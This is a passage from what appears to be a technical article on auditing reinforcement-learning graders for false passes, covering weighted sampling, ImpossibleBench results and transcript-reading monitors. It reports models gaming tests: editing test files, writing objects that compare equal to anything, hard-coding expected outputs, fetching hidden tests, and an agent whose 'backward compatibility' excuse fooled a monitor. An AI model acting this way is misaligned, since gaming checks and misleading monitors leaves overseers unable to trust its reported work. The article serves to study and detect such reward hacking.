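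Raw differences favour long outputs because each additional token can add to the total. Zhang encountered this problem when testing whether training had made false positives more likely than correct programs. The false positives were 24 to 29 tokens longer, which distorted the comparison. After matching for length, Zhang found no preference for false positives in either model tested, at a resolution of 0.001 to 0.0024 units of log-probability per token. So on MBPP, this frame would have done no better than a random sample of passes.

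### Checking suspicious outputs more often

An auditor usually has some idea which outputs look suspicious, such as those that edit a test file or score impossibly well. Checking mostly suspicious outputs finds more bugs, but the share of false passes in that sample greatly overstates the share in the whole population. To correct for this, the auditor can weight each sampled output by the inverse of its probability of being selected.

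Suppose a policy has 10,000 rewarded outputs and a simple filter flags 500 of them. The auditor checks a random sample of 100 flagged outputs and another of 100 unflagged outputs.

| Group | Outputs | Checked | Chance of selection | Found false | Weight | Estimated false passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 100 | 1 in 5 | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 100 | 1 in 95 | 2 | 95 | 190 |

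The estimated false share is 490/10,000, or 4.9%. Without weighting, it would be 62/200, or 31%. The weighted estimate is unbiased because an output with selection probability π contributes 1/π when the auditor picks it and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is 1. The same weights work for numerical scores if the auditor records how much each score exceeds the deserved one.

Oversampling doesn't necessarily make the estimate more precise. In this example it lowers the standard error only slightly, from about 1.5 points for a simple random sample of 200 to about 1.3. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the two false passes found in the unflagged group, each of which represents 95 outputs. Checking 31 flagged and 169 unflagged outputs would lower the standard error to about 1.1 points, but it would find only about 22 false passes to learn from instead of 62.

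Every rewarded output needs some chance of being selected for the audit. If the auditor had checked only flagged outputs, the estimate would have been 3% and would have missed the 190 false passes among the unflagged outputs. Even if a sample of 100 unflagged outputs had contained no false passes, the rule of three implies that up to 3% of the 9,500 unflagged outputs, or 285, could still be false passes.

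### Measuring the gap during training

The most direct check is to plot an oracle score beside the training reward. In the experiments with the logic checker and the fine-tuned judge, the two curves separated around steps 250 and 450, but the reward alone would have looked like steady progress. The oracle only has to grade a sample. If it grades 100 rewarded outputs at each checkpoint, a rise in the false share from 5% to 20% is more than three standard errors.

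It also helps to remeasure the grader's error rates on current outputs, because rates from before training can quickly become outdated. Gupta and Joshi describe training runs without reference answers, in which the model's most common answer to a question is treated as correct. At the start of one study, only 37% of these majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because when the majority answer is wrong, other wrong answers usually differ from it and correctly go unrewarded. This happens less as the model's answers become more alike. In a majority-vote run from another study, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

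An average error rate can also hide the prompts where the grader fails. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge without reference answers rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. An auditor should break error rates down by difficulty, especially as the policy moves on to harder problems.

An easier test for language-model graders is to reword the policy's answers without changing their content and score them again. Gupta and Joshi report that a policy trained on scores for its individual reasoning steps lost 43% of its reward gain when its answers were rephrased. A large drop suggests that the grader was rewarding the wording, if the rephrasing preserved the reasoning.

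Running the same policy in a second, hardened harness and comparing the scores measures the false credit from whatever the second harness blocks. Cursor did this with its sealed version of SWE-bench Pro. The difference is uncertain. If two runs give different results on a fifth of 731 tasks, for example, its standard error is about 1.7 points, so a difference of less than one point could easily be chance. The difference also doesn't show how a model cheated. Only the records of the runs reveal details like those Jain describes, where one agent found a website with the hidden tests and reference solution, and another obtained the hidden test files and hard-coded the error message a test expected.

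### Impossible tasks

If no honest solution can pass a task, every pass is a false positive, so counting false positives requires no oracle. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) builds such tasks by having a language model alter the tests in existing benchmarks. In the *one-off* version, one expected answer is wrong, such as 3 when the correct count is 2. In the *conflicting* version, the tests require two incompatible results for the same input.

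They used tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. To confirm that the SWE-bench tasks were impossible, they ran the altered tests on the reference solution and on the unrepaired code. They discarded tasks where either one passed, which removed 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. That left 349 SWE-bench tasks in each version. They skipped this check for the 103 LiveCodeBench tasks, which had no reference solutions.

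The models could read and edit the tests. The standard prompt told them to follow the task description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. The table shows results for the conflicting version.

| Model | Standard prompt | Looser prompt | Standard prompt with a way to report the task and quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 66% | 9% |
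| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 55% | much smaller drop than for the others |
| o3 | 49% | not given | 12% |

Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 also wrote objects that compared as equal to anything, or functions that changed their output depending on how many times they had been called. Making the tests read-only therefore helped most with Opus 4.1.

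Cheating rates depend so strongly on the set-up that they are hard to treat as a property of the model. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, changing the prompt lowered GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. Hiding the tests reduced cheating on SWE-bench to nearly zero but also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks. Models cheated more often on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones, possibly because a workaround in a complicated project requires some understanding of the code.

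Cheating on impossible tasks is also weak evidence of how often a model cheats when honest work can succeed. Gabor and colleagues found that GPT-5 hard-coded answers on 0.7% of the clearly specified problems, compared with four of the nine whose tests reject valid solutions or contradict the description. They also argue that correcting a faulty test would often be right if the instructions had not forbidden it.

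Impossible tasks are best at finding models that tamper with tests or write code for particular test inputs. They miss some other kinds of false credit. A copied reference solution fails them by design, so they would not have revealed the leaks in SWE-bench Pro. They also miss weak tests, because an honest but slightly wrong program usually fails the altered test too. Developers can use impossible tasks to check a policy during training, but should keep the results out of the reward, since any reward on such a task would reinforce cheating.

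### Models that read the transcripts

Reading the full record of each attempt takes people too long, so auditors often use a language model instead. Its accuracy varies greatly between tasks. Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 on transcripts of attempts that had passed impossible tasks by cheating. Both models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating attempts on LiveCodeBench. On SWE-bench, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

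In one case that Opus 4 missed, the task was to stop the web framework Django from using two outdated option names. The altered test required an old name to take priority over the new one. The agent made that change and justified it as "backward compatibility". The monitor accepted this explanation even though it contradicted the task.

Gabor and colleagues got better results on contest problems. On clearly specified problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and had no known misses. But the study's tables show only four confirmed hacks on those problems by Codex and Claude Code, the two agents in this comparison, and catching all four is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 53%. The researchers reviewed 27 cases by hand, nearly all flagged by a detector, and only spot-checked the rest, so their count would probably not include a hack that every detector missed.

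They also tested a simpler detector, which flags any program that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. Of the 14 programs it flagged, seven were hacks, three relied on rules of thumb that don't solve the general problem, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual input. Three more rule-of-thumb solutions by Claude Code also passed the hidden tests, because those tests covered too little.

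*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested detectors on 517 long conversations between a user and a coding agent, 268 of which contain a reward hack. A language model wrote the conversations, and software engineers checked them. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it saw one conversation at a time and 63% when it could compare several.

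The paper describes the second result as detecting 63% of all hacks, but the score is a *macro F1*, which is something else. F1 combines *recall*, the share of hacks the detector catches, with *precision*, the share of its alarms that are correct. Macro F1 averages that figure for hacks with the corresponding figure for harmless conversations. With the benchmark's nearly even mix, two very different detectors would both score about 63%:

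| Detector | Hacks caught | False alarms on harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 35% | 0% |
| Balanced | 63% | 37% |

A coin toss would score about 50% on the same mix, so 45% is worse than chance by this measure. A detector that caught only 12% of hacks and never raised a false alarm would also score about 45%. Some of the models may have behaved roughly this way. Deshpande and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms but missed most hacks.

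Detectors often treated a user's approval in the conversation as proof that nothing was wrong. They were much better at detecting test tampering than misuse of leaked information or tools. Using several models as auditors may not help much, because the three best agreed on 90.9% of cases and so probably share many mistakes. In an exploratory test of two leading models, Zhang also found that even the best reader did far worse on errors by those models than on errors by a weaker policy.

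An auditor with known error rates can still produce a usable estimate. If it catches a share *s* of false passes and wrongly flags a share *f* of legitimate ones, then

false share = (share flagged − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

This rearranges the straight-line equation from the first section to give the actual share of false passes. If the auditor flags 20% of passes, with *s* = 50% and *f* = 5%, that share is 33%. Using the 89% value of *s* from easier tasks would give 18%. The auditor therefore needs to be calibrated on the current policy's outputs, with people checking a random sample of both flagged and unflagged cases. Its flags can also define the suspicious group in the weighted sample above.

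OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal traffic. The system combines activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and automated investigation so that people can intervene before an incident escalates.

### What to report

Gupta and Joshi found that studies seldom describe their graders in enough detail for others to reproduce the errors. They recommend reporting the following:

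| Subject | Information to report |
|---|---|
| Grader | Name, version, settings for extracting answers, share of cases it can handle, level of detail at which it judges, and any limit on output length; the same grader details for the final evaluation, listed separately |
| Grader errors | False-positive and false-negative rates, or *J* with a confidence interval, on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training; whether errors are random or systematic; adversarial tests of language-model graders; rate of invalid responses |
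| Training | Oracle score beside the reward; results for both the final and the best checkpoint; success with several attempts as well as one; variation between random seeds |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; comparison runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone; benchmarks newer than the model and a test for memorized questions; results by problem and category |
| Training without reference answers | How often the reward is correct, as well as how often the substitute answer is |
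| Data | Checked reference answers; distillation data filtered with an oracle; published verdicts and code |

They also advise against using the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, as a sign that training is healthy.

Gupta and Joshi's list asks for error rates from the start and end of training, which would not show when an exploit appeared. That timing could matter for choosing a checkpoint. The list also omits the sampling frame, the number of outputs checked and the selection probabilities. Without these, readers can't tell whether a false share of 5% refers to all rewarded outputs or only to those that looked suspicious.

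### Auditing again after each repair

Fixing a bug removes one source of false credit, but optimization still pushes toward others. In the first section's worked example, a second trigger ten times rarer than the first would need only 33 more steps to take over. An audit before the repair would probably miss the second trigger because it would still be rare among rewarded outputs.

Language-model judges show the same pattern. Hardening the judge prevented collapse in Li, Wu and Liu's runs, but Gupta and Joshi report that a new search still found strings that the hardened judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. This is why the adversarial loops for repairing benchmarks start a new search after each repair.

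A clean audit is therefore valid only for the policy and grader it examined. Auditors should draw a new sample after each change to the grader, and at intervals even if the grader stays the same. On the LeetCode tasks where the model could replace the test function, hacking declined after about ten steps and returned after about step 25. An auditor who sampled between those points could have concluded that the problem had gone away.

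### When the oracle becomes a target

Audit results are useful because people act on them. They keep the checkpoint with the best oracle score, or keep a reward change because the oracle score went up. Each such decision selects for outputs the oracle scores highly, including those it overrates.

Part of this is the optimizer's curse. If ten checkpoints have the same true accuracy of about 50% and an oracle grades 500 independent outputs from each, each score has a standard error of 2.2 points. The highest of the ten scores will exceed the true accuracy by about 3.4 points on average. Grading new outputs from the highest-scoring checkpoint removes this bias.

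Repeated use of the same test set can cause larger errors. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine-learning competitions that show entrants their score on a hidden set of questions. An entrant submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. With 1,000 yes-or-no questions and 400 random submissions, the combined entry scores about 64% on the hidden set. Its accuracy on new questions is still 50%, because it is built from random guesses. Each score gives the entrant a little information about the hidden answers, and the vote combines that information.

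Their remedy is a leaderboard that changes an entrant's published score only when a new submission beats their previous best by more than a fixed margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so entrants learn nothing from small lucky gains.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) address the same problem in *The Reusable Holdout*. A *holdout* is data that an analyst sets aside to test conclusions. It gives reliable answers if the analyst chooses the conclusions beforehand, but not if its earlier answers influence later choices. In one demonstration the labels were random, so no classifier could do better than chance. Yet when an analyst used an ordinary holdout to help choose variables, the resulting classifier appeared to work well on that holdout.

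Their procedure compares a model's accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns only the training accuracy. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout accuracy with random noise added and deducts from a fixed budget. The analyst learns about the holdout mainly when the training data have been misleading, so the same holdout can answer many more questions.

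In an oracle audit, the auditor could similarly tell the training team only whether the reward exceeds the oracle score by more than, say, five points, and withhold the exact score. That would be enough to stop a run in which the policy is exploiting a bug, but it would give the team little to optimize.

New samples and coarse answers protect against chance errors in the oracle's score, but not against systematic errors, which recur on every new sample. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained with reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger "gold" judge the researchers used as an oracle. The policies' answers won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. Detecting this requires a second oracle that makes different mistakes, such as human readers or an executable test, and whose results aren't used to train or select models.
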